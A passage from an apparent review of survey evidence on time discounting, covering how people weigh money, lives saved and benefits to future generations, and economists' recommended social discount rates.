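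A similar pattern in two tasks could still have two different causes, so Enke and colleagues tested their explanation in other ways. They asked 645 people how sure they were of their answers and repeated some of the questions. People gave a different answer the second time on 60% of the repeated questions. When people were sure and consistent, their discount rate fell only a tenth as much over longer waits as it did in the other answers. The researchers infer that mistakes account for at least 90% of the fall. This estimate is less secure than the experimental results, because people who are sure and consistent may differ from others in more than their arithmetic.

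The researchers also made the questions harder. They wrote $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", or disguised the dates in the same way, and allowed 25 seconds. Participants became less sure of their answers, and the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger.

When the researchers moved both payments several months into the future, participants became about 4 percentage points more patient, and the shrinking tasks showed no such effect. So present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate money, appears to be real but much smaller than the shape of their answers suggests.

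When questions are difficult, mistakes can make people who do not discount at all look impatient. For them, $50 later is worth $50 now, the highest value on the list, so any mistake lowers the value. In the Global Preference Survey, too, a mistake by a perfectly patient person can only move them down the scale. Mistakes can move very impatient people up the scale, but researchers would look for a rate of zero only among people who accept the smallest premium on offer.

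### Private money and public projects

People also answer differently when the benefits are public. *Cross Elasticities in Dual Discounting* (Disque, Drupp and Groom, 2025), a plan for an experiment, describes two earlier studies of this. Howard (2013) compared private choices with choices on behalf of society and found some evidence that ρ differs between them. He also found some signs that η differs, though these depended on the statistical model. Venmans and Groom (2021) asked about several environmental goods and found some evidence that ρ differs among them. Their respondents' aversion to inequality also changed with the context.

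None of these comparisons would let a researcher safely apply a person's discount rate for one kind of benefit to another. The evidence is still thin, and it concerns averages. People who are more patient about private benefits might still be more patient about public projects, even if their rates for the two differ.

Questions about cash mix ρ with the effect of growth, and Disque and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. Respondents choose between an earlier benefit and one 20 years later. The benefit is ordinary consumption in some scenarios and forests or air quality in others. The researchers tell respondents how fast consumption and the environment will grow or shrink, using randomly drawn rates of up to 5% a year in either direction.

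The researchers then use the Ramsey rule to calculate η and ρ. If a respondent's discount rate is 3.5% when consumption grows by 2% a year and 0.5% when it shrinks by 1%, η must be 1 and ρ must be 1.5%. With many respondents and many growth rates, the researchers fit a line through the answers, and ρ is the line's value at zero growth. Each respondent also answers a set of questions in which only the timing differs.

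The plan also extends the ordinary Ramsey rule, which has only one effect of growth. The value of extra consumption may depend on the state of the environment, and the value of an extra forest may depend on how rich people are. Disque and colleagues therefore estimate four effects of growth, and test whether ρ is the same for consumption and the environment.

Several features address weaknesses of the earlier surveys. Respondents can show a negative discount rate, so the survey can also record a rate of zero. The researchers discard a set of answers if the respondent prefers a tiny benefit to an enormous one. After each set, respondents use a slider to show how certain they are, a precaution Disque and colleagues take from the work on complexity. The results still depend on respondents accepting the stated growth rates, and benefits 20 years away would go largely to people alive today.

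### Orderings and levels

Researchers have better evidence for who is more patient than for how patient anyone is. Comparisons are most reliable among people in the same country, who face the same prices and the same doubts about whether they will be paid. In the 61-country survey, differences between countries never accounted for more than 20% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation is within countries. Personal debts and arithmetic skill can still distort the ranking.

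Countries also rank in a fairly similar order from one survey to the next, which supports the claim that Swedes are more likely than Nigerians to wait for a larger payment. This does not show that Swedes care more about the future, because a Nigerian who cares just as much may have better reasons to take the money now.

There is no comparable agreement on the level of discounting. The student who wanted $150 in one year or $1,000 in ten has an annual rate of 50% by the first answer and 26% by the second, and neither figure is an estimate of ρ. Averages also depend on the rates a researcher assumes for people whose answers fall beyond the end of the scale. In Gallup International's poll, the 46% who turned down a doubling could have rates of 100% or 1,000%.

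## Surveys that weigh lives saved now against lives saved later

From about 1990, economists asked people to compare lives saved at different dates. Someone who takes $100 today rather than later may simply want the interest, but saved lives don't earn interest, so a respondent who would rather save people now must have some other reason.

Questions about lives can also cover much longer periods than questions about money. Respondents won't be alive to collect a payment in 100 years, but they can still have a view on whether the government should prevent deaths then.

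*Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs*, a 1990 article, uses nuclear waste as an example. Safer disposal protects people alive today when they are older, as well as people born later. Economists can estimate how people discount their own future safety from a model of how they spend and save over a lifetime. That method doesn't work for people born in 2100, who have not yet made any spending or saving decisions.

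American regulators had a practical reason to ask how people weigh lives saved now against lives saved later. In 1991 a US appeals court overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on asbestos products, partly because the agency had discounted the rules' future costs but not the lives they would save. The White House budget office had argued for years that agencies should discount both at the same rate.

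### 100 lives now or 200 lives in 25 years

Cropper, Aydede and Portney conducted three telephone surveys for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994): about 1,000 households in Maryland in late 1990, 564 in the Washington area the next spring, and 1,000 across the United States that autumn.

In the basic version, respondents heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 in 25 years unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. A second question made B more attractive to people who had chosen A, and less attractive to people who had chosen B.

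The question is abstract because real examples distracted people in written trials. Cropper and her colleagues had described programmes such as burning or burying hazardous waste, and people disliked incineration so much that they paid little attention to how many lives each programme would save, or when.

One choice shows only whether a person's break-even number is above or below the number offered, so the researchers offered different numbers to different people and looked for the point at which half would choose each programme. With a 25-year delay, for example, 51% still chose to save lives now when the later programme would save five times as many, and the halfway point was about six times as many.

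| Delay | Survey | Later lives equal to one life today (median) | Yearly discount rate on lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | National | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington area | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | about 45 | 3.8% |

These are logarithmic rates, so the 16.8% in the first row would be 18.3% with yearly compounding.

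The yearly discount rate falls steeply as the delay grows, as it does for money. The Maryland survey asked half the households about lives saved in 25 years and half about lives saved in 100 years. A life saved in 25 years counted for a sixth as much as one saved today, and a life saved in 100 years for about a 45th. Between years 25 and 100, the weight shrank by only about 2.7% a year.

People were also more divided than the median suggests. At 100 years, 47% of respondents chose to save 100 people today rather than 7,000 people later, while about 10% at each delay chose the later programme even when it would save fewer people. The median break-even ratio at 100 years was about 45 later lives to 1 today, so only about 3% of respondents had ratios between 45 and 70. Because that share is smaller than the margin of error in a sample of 442, a slightly different sample could easily have put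 the median above 70.

### People who always chose the present

In two of the surveys, the researchers asked people who had chosen the present both times to explain why in their own words.

| Reason for always saving lives today | Washington area (25 and 50 years) | National (5 and 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| People should live day by day | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Technology will provide other ways to save people in the future | 31.3% | 22.8% |
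| The future is uncertain | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| The life saved may be my own or a relative's | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Saving lives now means more lives in the future | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| We should solve the problem now | – | 9.7% |

The remaining respondents gave other reasons, said that the present programme saved more lives, or didn't know.

Of these reasons, living day by day is the closest to pure time preference. The answers about technology and uncertainty are predictions. A person can value someone living in 2090 exactly as much as someone living today and still choose to save people now because they expect medicine to have improved by then. In the Washington survey, 47% of the people who always chose the present gave technology or uncertainty as their reason.

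Beliefs of this kind can produce high discount rates even if ρ is zero. Suppose a respondent gives all lives equal weight but thinks there is a 50% chance that the people in danger in 25 years will be safe anyway. They should ask for 200 later lives in exchange for 100 now, which a researcher would record as a rate of 2.8%. They would have to put that chance at 83% to match the median answer of six lives for one, and at about 98% to match the answer for 100 years. So beliefs about progress could explain a good part of the discounting, but they could explain all of it only if most people's beliefs were extreme.

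In the national survey, 8.7% of those asked about a five-year delay and 12% of those asked about a ten-year delay said, when pressed, that they would never choose the later programme, however many lives it saved. Economists record these respondents as having very high discount rates, but these respondents may just think that a government should rescue the people who are in danger now.

Another part of the survey suggests that many people pay little attention to the numbers. Cropper and colleagues also asked whether to save younger or older people, with everyone saved immediately. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds. About 40% would have saved 200 people aged 40 rather than 6,000 people aged 60. That choice involves no delay, yet a similar share stuck with one side at 30 to 1. If many respondents first decide which group deserves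 help and then disregard the numbers, their answers will imply very high discount rates whatever the question is about.

### Self-interest, children and money

People may also have been thinking of themselves. In the national survey, 40% said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than others to choose saving lives now. But at delays of 25 years or more, the discount rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points with each extra decade of age, which fits the idea that older people expect to gain less from later programmes.

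Parents with children under 18 at home also had higher rates at these long delays, by about 1.5 percentage points, but not at 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, since in 25 years they will be adults who can look after themselves. If that is right, some high discount rates come from people who care deeply about a particular person's future.

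Income and education made no difference. Poorer households usually discount money more steeply, but there is no obvious reason why they should care less about later deaths.

In the national survey, people also chose between a lottery prize of $10,000 today and one of $30,000 in five or ten years. The median discount rate on money over five years was 20%, close to the 16.8% for lives. People who always took the $10,000 also had higher discount rates for lives. Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that the public seemed to discount lives at about the same rate as money, as the budget office wanted.

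The similarity between the two discount rates is weaker support than it looks. Both questions were asked in the same format during the same 12- to 15-minute phone call, and people who heard the question about lives first had discount rates for lives about 20% lower than those who heard the lottery question first. Hearing the lottery question first may have made people more inclined to prefer earlier benefits. And if factors such as doubt about the future raise both rates, the rates could be similar even if neither measures how much people care about later generations.

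### The same question in Sweden

Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, asked 850 Swedes to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives in future generations. They estimated discount rates of 25% a year at 20 years, 12% at 50 years and 8% at 100 years.

The pattern is the same as in the United States, but the discount rate is much higher. At 8% a year, one life today counts as much as about 2,200 lives in a century, against about 45 for the median American. Differences in wording and statistics are a likelier explanation than Swedes caring fifty times less than Americans about people in the next century, particularly since Sweden is among the most patient countries in surveys about money. The Swedish question contrasted "own" and "future" generations, while the American one gave only dates. When many people choose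 the present at every number on offer, the estimate also depends heavily on the curve that the researchers fit to the answers. Even within the American data, the rate at five years is 16.8% using the median and 27.4% using the mean of a fitted normal distribution.

A year later, in *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future* (1997), Johannesson and Johansson asked one group of Swedes to weigh saving 100 lives today against saving some number of future lives, and another group to weigh saving 100 future lives against saving some number today. A person with stable preferences would give matching answers: if 100 lives now are worth 4,500 in a century, then 100 lives in a century are worth about two now. In telephone interviews with about 1,700 people, the direction of the question had a major effect on the trade-off. Frederick's results with money and with future generations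 also suggest that wording matters.

### Ten lives now, and how many in 150 years?

All of these surveys used choice questions. Foltyn-Zarychta (2021), in *Future-Generation Perception*, instead asked Polish households matching questions, which can record a discount rate of exactly zero, and looked specifically for people who gave the future full weight.

Respondents read about a flood-control programme that would save 10 people now. They then stated how many people a second programme, taking effect after 10, 30, 90 or 150 years, would have to save to be just as good. A second set of questions replaced the 10 lives with a lottery win of 100 zloty (about €22). In both sets, the "present" benefit would arrive after one year, so that nobody would favour it just because it was immediate and certain.

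Foltyn-Zarychta turned each answer into a yearly rate with the formula

r = ln(B/A) / n

where A is the present benefit, B is the later benefit that the respondent considers just as good, and n is the delay in years. Someone who would need to save 40 people in 30 years to match 10 people now has a rate of ln(40/10)/30, or 4.6% a year. Someone who answers 10 has a rate of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Here the respondent has stated the equality in so many words, and the formula only restates it.

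The average discount rate for lives fell from 13.7% at 10 years to 2.6% at 150 years, while the rate for money fell from 24% to 3.4%. The rates for lives correspond to typical answers (geometric means) of about 39 lives at 10 years and about 500 at 150 years.

Part of the fall in rates at longer delays is arithmetic and doesn't reflect growing concern for distant generations. Someone who ignores the delay and always equates 10 lives now with 20 later gets a rate of 6.9% at 10 years, 2.3% at 30, 0.8% at 90 and 0.5% at 150. Even an answer of a million lives in 150 years gives a rate of only 7.7%. Foltyn-Zarychta notes that studies with long delays tend to find rates of 2% to 4%, but those rates would be fairly close even if people's answers differed wildly.

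The most common answer for lives was 10 at every delay, which implies a zero discount rate. At 10 years, 34% of respondents gave this answer, and from 30 years on about 20% did. For money, the share with a zero rate was less than half as large. Very few people asked for fewer later lives than present ones (3.8% at 10 years and under 2% at 150).

Foltyn-Zarychta sent invitations by email and social networks to a nationally representative list, using contacts supplied by a research centre at the University of Economics in Katowice. She estimates that they reached between 3,500 and 5,000 people. Of these, 502 (10% to 14%) returned a questionnaire, and she kept 471 after removing incomplete and extreme answers. The sample resembles Poland in age, sex and household size, but has somewhat more graduates and richer households. People willing to spend time on an online questionnaire about future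 generations may also care about them more than most, so one in five cannot be taken as the figure for Poles in general.

### Other counts of zero

Two earlier studies also found many people with a rate of zero. One is a set of experiments that the psychologist Gretchen Chapman published in 2001, on which Foltyn-Zarychta modelled her own delays. Foltyn-Zarychta reports that 26% to 28% of the answers about lives in Chapman's study implied a zero rate, close to the Polish result. Unlike Foltyn-Zarychta, Chapman found no difference between lives, health and money.

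Foltyn-Zarychta also cites work by Martin Luckert and Wiktor Adamowicz in which more than half of respondents chose a zero rate. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it concerns income rather than lives. In their 1990 paper, *On Empirical Measures of the Social Rate of Discount*, students of natural resource economics at the University of Alberta imagined they had received a forest or a farm that they could pass on to their heirs. They chose among several patterns of yearly income, some starting high and falling, others cyclical, and one constant forever. Choosing constant income counted as a discount rate of zero.

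Of 50 students, 27 chose constant income from their own forest, and 27 did so for their own farm. When the public owned the forest or farm, 42 chose constant income in each case. But the two economists point out that students may not have understood discounting, or may have liked stability. Constant yield is also a familiar ideal in forestry, so students of natural resources had probably heard it recommended.

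Answers can reflect concerns other than time preference. In an earlier round with different students, a few in a group of 19 wanted the public resource to pay out faster than their own, explaining that the money would help reduce the government's deficit.

In the published version, Luckert and Adamowicz (1993), *Empirical measures of factors affecting social rates of discount*, respondents tended to discount income from a forest less than income from stocks and bonds. If people value future dollars from a forest more than future dollars from shares, some of the zero discount rates reflect feelings about forests.

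### What "the same number" means

A Polish respondent who types 10 in all four boxes about lives may believe that a person's life has the same value whenever that person lives. Two of the results fit this reading. Zero discounting was more than twice as common for lives as for money, and people who gave to charity more often were less likely to discount lives.

Other results don't fit well with the idea that zero-discounters consider dates morally irrelevant. People who considered environmental protection more important were more likely to discount future lives, the reverse of what one would expect. The share of zero-discounters also fell from 34% for a 10-year delay to about 20% for a 30-year delay, but someone who held that view should give the same answer for both. Some people may not discount over ten years because the delay seems too short to matter.

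A respondent may also type 10 because they refuse to trade one life against another. Any other number would imply that some people are worth less, and the online form offered no obvious way to object. Repeating the number in a matching question gives them a discount rate of zero, but in a choice question the same person might insist on saving whoever is in danger now, like the 8.7% and 12% in the American survey who would never switch, and get one of the highest rates in the sample.

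Some respondents probably repeated the number 10 because it was already on the page, they had eight such questions to answer, and repeating it was easier than working out what a life in 2171 is worth. If people were equally lazy about the money questions, laziness could explain zero discounting of lives for at most about 10% of respondents, the total share who did not discount money at the longer delays. At least another 10% would then have repeated the number for some other reason. But comparing lives is harder and more unpleasant than comparing sums of money, so people may choose the easy answer more often there.

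The opposite error is just as possible. Someone who gives all lives equal weight but expects better flood defences by 2050 may ask for 15 or 20 later lives, and the formula then gives them a positive discount rate. So the 20% includes people who don't give all lives equal weight and leaves out some who do.

Asking people who typed 10 why they did so would separate some of these groups. Cropper and colleagues put a similar question to people who always chose the same programme. Researchers can also offer a few fixed policies so that nobody has to invent a number, as in the British survey of nearly 10,000 people reported in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*.

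## Surveys that ask people to choose between generations

Some surveys name generations instead of years, asking respondents to divide saved lives or prevented floods among their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Most people choose an equal split or give the later generations more. But when Cropper and colleagues asked Americans about saving lives now or in 25 years, the median answer implied that one life saved now was worth six saved later. The same people could give both answers, because the two kinds of question bring different considerations to mind.

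### One experiment, seven formats

In a 2003 experiment with 401 respondents, Shane Frederick asked about lives saved now or in the future in seven formats, including choice questions, matching questions, ratings and sequences. The discount rates implied by the answers varied widely with the format, and in many formats respondents showed no preference for the present generation.

Matching questions produced lower rates than choice questions. Frederick suspected that people infer from the choice format what the researcher expects of them. Someone asked to choose between saving 100 lives now and 200 later may assume, because the question was asked, that there is a good case for saving the 100.

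Another survey format names the generations whose lives would be saved. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports that Frederick asked registered voters and students to choose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in "your generation". The other would save 100 in the respondent's generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Given only these two options, 80% chose the equal split.

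A discount rate of zero doesn't explain this result. Both programmes save 300 lives, so someone who looks only at the total should find them equally good at a zero rate and prefer to save all 300 now at any positive rate. Unless the 80% gave later lives more weight than present ones, many of them must have cared about how the benefits were spread, which an ordinary discount rate leaves out.

Someone who discounts the future steeply can look impartial if she also cares about how the saved lives are spread across generations. Suppose a respondent gives her children's generation half the weight of her own and her grandchildren's a quarter. She also thinks the first lives saved in any generation matter most, so the value of saving lives there grows with the square root of their number. Saving 300 lives in her own generation is then worth √300, or about 17.3. Saving 100 in each of the three generations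 is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5, so she chooses the equal split.

Another survey might ask her how many lives in her children's generation would be as good as 100 in her own. She would say 400, because half of √400 equals √100. If the generations are 25 years apart, a researcher would infer a discount rate of 5.7% a year. Her values are the same in both surveys, but she looks impartial in one and appears to discount the future steeply in the other.

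Frederick's explanation is that question formats evoke or suppress considerations such as uncertainty. When a question gives a date 25 or 100 years away, people may wonder whether medicine will have improved by then or whether the programme will still exist. A card that lists lives saved in "your children's generation" presents them as already secured, and it may also make people think of their own family. Neither format neutrally measures how much people value future lives.

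### Three policies for three generations

Frederick offered two policies, an equal split and one that gave later generations nothing. The British researchers who built on this choice offered three. They put their questions in the Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, which the Office for National Statistics ran with a random sample of British households. Interviewers visited each household to question one randomly selected adult, and the response rate was 50% to 55%.

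Each respondent saw a card with three health policies that would cost the same, start next year and run for 30 years. Each policy would save six million lives, divided differently among generations, but the government could afford only one. The equal split proved popular, and the researchers worried that people were picking it because it looked fair. In later months they replaced it with a policy that saved more lives in each successive generation. They then repeated both versions with disastrous floods in place of deaths, in case mentioning children's lives had stirred people's emotions.

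| Policy (benefits to own, children's and grandchildren's generation) | Lives, first version | Lives, second version | Floods, first version | Floods, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most for own generation (3, 2, 1) | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| Nothing for own generation (0, 3, 3) | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| Equal split (2, 2, 2) | 54% | – | 40% | – |
| More for each later generation (1, 2, 3) | – | 51% | – | 40% |
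| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

(One unit stands for a million lives saved or 100 floods prevented.)

At the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate at the time, the policy that does most for the present generation is worth 1.3 times as much as the equal split and 2.75 times as much as the policy that gives the present generation nothing. Fewer than a third of respondents chose the policy that does most for the present generation in each of the four versions.

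The researchers concluded that most people favour policies weighted towards future generations. The first version doesn't quite show this, because only 26% chose the policy that put later generations ahead, and an equal split favours nobody. The second version is better evidence, because 73% of respondents chose one of the two policies that would save more lives among their grandchildren's generation than among their own, and 61% did so for floods.

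Part of that majority may have been looking for a compromise, since people choosing among three options often avoid the extremes. In both versions, the most popular policy gave the respondent's own generation more than one alternative did and less than the other. It was almost as popular when it gave the generations 1, 2 and 3 million lives (51%) as when it gave them 2 million each (54%). But more than a fifth of respondents chose an extreme, the policy that gave their own generation nothing.

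These answers show which of three policies people prefer, but not their discount rates. Someone who chooses the policy that favours the present could have a rate of 0.1% or 10%, since any positive rate puts it first. Taken literally, someone who chooses to save 1, 2 and 3 million lives in successive generations has a negative rate and values a grandchild's life above a contemporary's. Probably few people believe that. They may expect their grandchildren to face greater dangers, or feel that their own generation has already had its share. Every policy saved the same total number of lives, so nobody had to say how many lives they would give up to treat the generations fairly.

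Older people were more likely to favour their own generation in all four versions, with the odds rising by about 1% for each year of age. For saving lives, the odds of favouring their own generation were 1.4 to 1.5 times as high among people who had never been responsible for a child as among those who had raised children. Even so, at least 73% of the British respondents without children did not choose the policy that favoured their own generation. In the United States, by contrast, Cropper and colleagues had found that parents with children at home leaned towards saving lives now.

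### Policies that pay off after one's death

If people discount future lives out of self-interest, their support for a policy should drop sharply once its benefits would arrive too late for them to see. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) tested this with 2,405 British adults from an online panel, about 800 in each of three age groups. Each respondent chose eight times between two invented policies for saving British lives. The policies varied at random in cost, policy area, number of lives saved (from 500 to 100,000) and how soon the benefits would arrive.

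Some respondents saw the delay before a policy's benefits given in years, up to 100. Others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it. People chose policies with benefits within their lifetime 8 percentage points more often than those with benefits shortly after it, and 14 points more often than those with benefits long after it.

Support fell steadily as the delay grew and did not drop sharply at the end of life. Among people over 55, who could mostly expect to live another 10 to 30 years, lengthening the delay from 10 to 30 years reduced support for a policy by 10 points. Lengthening it from 30 to 50 years reduced support by another 9, although most of them would be dead in either case. Among people aged 20 to 34, support fell by only 4 points between 50 and 65 years, the period in which they could expect to die, and by 12 points between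 65 and 100 years. The loss per year of delay was about the same, since the second period is 35 years long and the first is 15.

Parents and people without children showed the same pattern, as did people on the left and right and people who strongly endorsed equal concern for everyone, near or far. The number of lives mattered more than the timing. Respondents much preferred a policy that saved 100,000 lives far in the future to one that saved 500 in their own lifetime.

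Barnfield's respondents preferred earlier benefits, whereas most people in the other British survey gave later generations as much as their own or more. The two surveys used different samples and asked different questions. Each of Barnfield's policies delivered its benefits at a single time, so respondents could not spread them, and nothing on the screen mentioned their children. The preference for earlier benefits was moderate, as respondents still chose a policy that would deliver its benefits long after their deaths about four in ten of the times it was offered.

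Barnfield thinks uncertainty may explain most of what remains. The longer a policy takes to produce benefits, the more governments have a chance to drop it, regardless of who is alive by then.

### Concern for the future and trust in government

In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) examined whether doubts of this kind explain why people don't support policies that would help future generations. In 2019 they surveyed between 1,084 and 1,298 people in each of Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born. The share who answered 5 or more was 54% in South Korea, 74% in Sweden, 83% in Spain and 95% in China. Since 5 is the midpoint, these figures include neutral respondents. In all four countries, a majority also answered 5 or more when asked whether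 they would accept a lower standard of living so that people in the future could lead better lives.

The researchers then asked about support for a policy that would cost people today something and benefit people later. Respondents were randomly assigned to hear about reducing either global warming or the national debt. Some also heard how the government would do it, for instance by raising taxes or paying for research. Mentioning taxes lowered support, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, by 1.1 points in Spain, 0.9 in Sweden, 0.7 in South Korea and 0.25 in China.

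To compare concern with trust, Fairbrother and colleagues combined the questions about future people into one index, and questions about trust in parliament, business, the news media and university research centres into another. They then estimated how much support for the policies rose with one standard deviation more of each:

| Country | More concern for future people | More trust in institutions |
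|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| Spain | +0.84 | +0.53 |
| South Korea | +0.66 | +0.61 |
| China | +0.43 | +0.76 |

On average, trust in government matters as much as concern for future generations, so someone who cares a great deal about them may still oppose a carbon tax, expecting the government to waste the money. Counting that person as a heavy discounter would be a mistake.

Fairbrother and colleagues suggest in places that distrust is the more important reason for weak support. The table doesn't support this, since concern mattered more in Spain and trust mattered more in China. Their stronger evidence is that support for a policy correlated most closely with confidence that it would work. But they also found that hearing about a tax made people less confident when later asked about government actions unrelated to taxes. Some people apparently doubt a policy's benefits because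 they already dislike it, which would explain part of the correlation. The researchers also did not vary trust at random, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could explain some of its apparent effect.

The survey also found that, in all four countries, people who expected living standards to rise were more willing to sacrifice for future generations. This fits badly with the Ramsey rule, which gives people less reason to sacrifice for descendants they expect to be richer. The researchers explain this by saying that optimists trust institutions and believe their sacrifices will do some good. An economist who inferred ρ from the Ramsey rule without accounting for this would conclude that optimists have an unusually low ρ, when they may only have more faith in the government.

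### How many generations ahead

Respondents' grandchildren are close relatives, and many people in that generation may already be alive. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked how far beyond grandchildren people's concern extends. The title refers to a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation after them. The researchers ran five studies with 3,876 Americans from an online panel and counted a generation as 25 years.

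The researchers first separated out people who expressed high concern for others at every distance in time. These "impartial" respondents made up 16% to 23% of the samples in three of the studies. A similar share of Polish respondents valued lives equally at delays of 30 years or more, but the Poles stated a trade-off between lives, while the Americans only rated their concern.

When the researchers asked how many future generations people should have in mind in collective decisions, the impartial group's average answer was 19 and everyone else's was 9. For government decisions, the averages were 14 and 8. Among the less impartial majority, the standard deviation was about twice the average, so a few very large answers probably pulled the averages up.

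In another study, respondents rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Among those who were not impartial, the average fell below 1 at the eighth generation, and the researchers note that this closely matches the Haudenosaunee seven-generation principle. But the eighth generation's average was 0.92, so the match depends heavily on using 1 as the cutoff. The impartial group still averaged 1.22 for the fiftieth generation, 1,250 years from now. That is well below the maximum of 3, so even this group may discount the distant future somewhat.

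The format of the question mattered here too. In that study, respondents could rate every generation highly. When respondents instead had to divide 100 points of concern between the present generation and the next 100, they gave the present generation more than half on average, compared with about one point under an equal split.

A short exercise also raised concern for future generations. Some respondents imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and picking up the pieces so that nobody would get hurt, then read and wrote about arguments that future people matter whenever they live. Their concern was about a third of a standard deviation higher than that of people who did not do the exercise. By the researchers' measure, this extended their concern from 250 years ahead to 1,000.

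The effect on the ratings was modest but the change in years was huge, probably because ratings decline so slowly over distant generations that a small increase moves the cut-off a long way. Respondents had also just read that future people matter, so they had a good idea of what the researchers hoped to hear. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three further studies, with 8,775 participants, in which such exercises raised concern even when concern for one group came at the expense of another.

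### Answers that cost nothing

None of these respondents had to give up anything to back their answers, and people readily agree with generous statements. SoGive, a group that researches charities, commissioned a survey of 502 people in the UK. Respondents tended to agree that future generations "are equal in moral importance to people who are already alive", averaging 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed slightly more, at 5.0, that we should give priority to people in need now over those not yet born. SoGive suspects that many respondents simply agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, though a person can hold both views, for example because present needs are urgent and later generations will be able to help themselves. In a second sample of 500, matched to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, people again agreed more strongly with putting present needs first.

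SoGive also asked the first group whether it was better to save one person today or some larger number of people in 500 years. Among those who answered consistently, 218 preferred to save 1,000 future people and 91 preferred to save the one person today. Preferring the 1,000 implies a discount rate below 1.4% a year. Someone who discounted at 3% a year would save the one person today unless the alternative was to save more than 2.6 million future people. However, few people have any feeling for 500 years of compounding, and many probably just thought that 1,000 is a lot more than one.

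Respondents may also want to make a good impression. In the British survey of three policies, people gave their answers to an interviewer in person. Law and colleagues introduced their question about the number of generations by calling the duty to protect the world for future generations "a universal value that most people share", which makes zero an awkward answer. Fairbrother and colleagues acknowledge that their results may have the same problem. Support fell when they mentioned taxes, which suggests that some of the goodwill disappears when people think about the cost.

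However, Law and colleagues cite earlier studies in which impartial respondents gave more to charities that help future people and worked harder to raise money for them. So ratings of concern can help identify who cares more about the future, even if they exaggerate how much most people would give up for it.

The samples also come only from Britain, the United States, Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. None comes from Africa, South Asia or Latin America, where most people are poorer and a sacrifice for later generations would be harder for them. Their descendants may also be much richer than they are, which under the Ramsey rule is another reason to put the present first. But people in these regions may feel stronger obligations to their descendants.

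## What economists and philosophers recommend

Most surveys of the public infer discount rates from choices about money or lives, but specialists can name a rate directly. Two surveys have asked economists and philosophers what rate a society should use for projects whose effects last more than a century, and what ρ, the discount rate on wellbeing, should be. An expert who answers zero for ρ is explicitly recommending a zero rate on wellbeing. Researchers also used expert answers to convert the Global Preference Survey's patience scores into discount rates for work such as *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025).

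### What 2,160 economists told Martin Weitzman

In the first large survey of this kind, *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) emailed economists with PhDs and asked what real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a mean of 3.96%, a median of 3% and a most common answer of 2%. $1,000 of climate damage 30 years from now counts for 77 cents today at a rate of 27% a year, and for nearly $2,500 at −3%.

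Weitzman's question left unclear what the economists were reporting. Freeman and Groom (2014) point out in *Positively gamma discounting* that the words "interest rate" suggest a forecast of market returns, while the mention of climate change suggests an ethical judgement. Weitzman also invited respondents to answer "off the top of your head".

If the economists were forecasting interest rates, asking another thousand would bring the average closer to the truth, unless they all made the same mistakes. Some of their errors would cancel out. But if they disagreed about what people now owe to people in 2200, a larger survey would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Weitzman averaged the economists' discount factors, which produces a rate that falls over time. This method is easier to defend if the disagreement is ethical.

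Economists can also reach the same discount rate from different assumptions. Under the Ramsey rule, an economist who expects 2% growth could reach 4% with a ρ of zero and an η of 2, or with a ρ of 3% and an η of 0.5. Some respondents may also have added a premium because the benefits of climate projects are uncertain. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, suggest that disagreement about this premium could explain part of the wide spread in rates.

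### Asking for each part of the rate

Drupp and colleagues designed their 2014 survey to separate these parts. They searched 103 leading economics journals for authors who had published on social discounting since 2000 and found 627. Of these, 185 (30%) gave numbers. The response rate is 42% counting people who sent only comments, explained why they would not answer, or replied after the survey closed.

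The economists imagined advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. They gave a single global figure for each part of the Ramsey rule and for the risk-free interest rate, over a period of more than 100 years. Then they recommended a social discount rate and gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with. The questionnaire's instructions were to treat the benefits as already adjusted for risk, so nobody had to add a risk premium.

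| Answer | Median | Mean | Most common | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 2% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

The economists came fairly close to agreeing on the overall discount rate. About 77% were comfortable with 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% was accepted by 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% by 31%.

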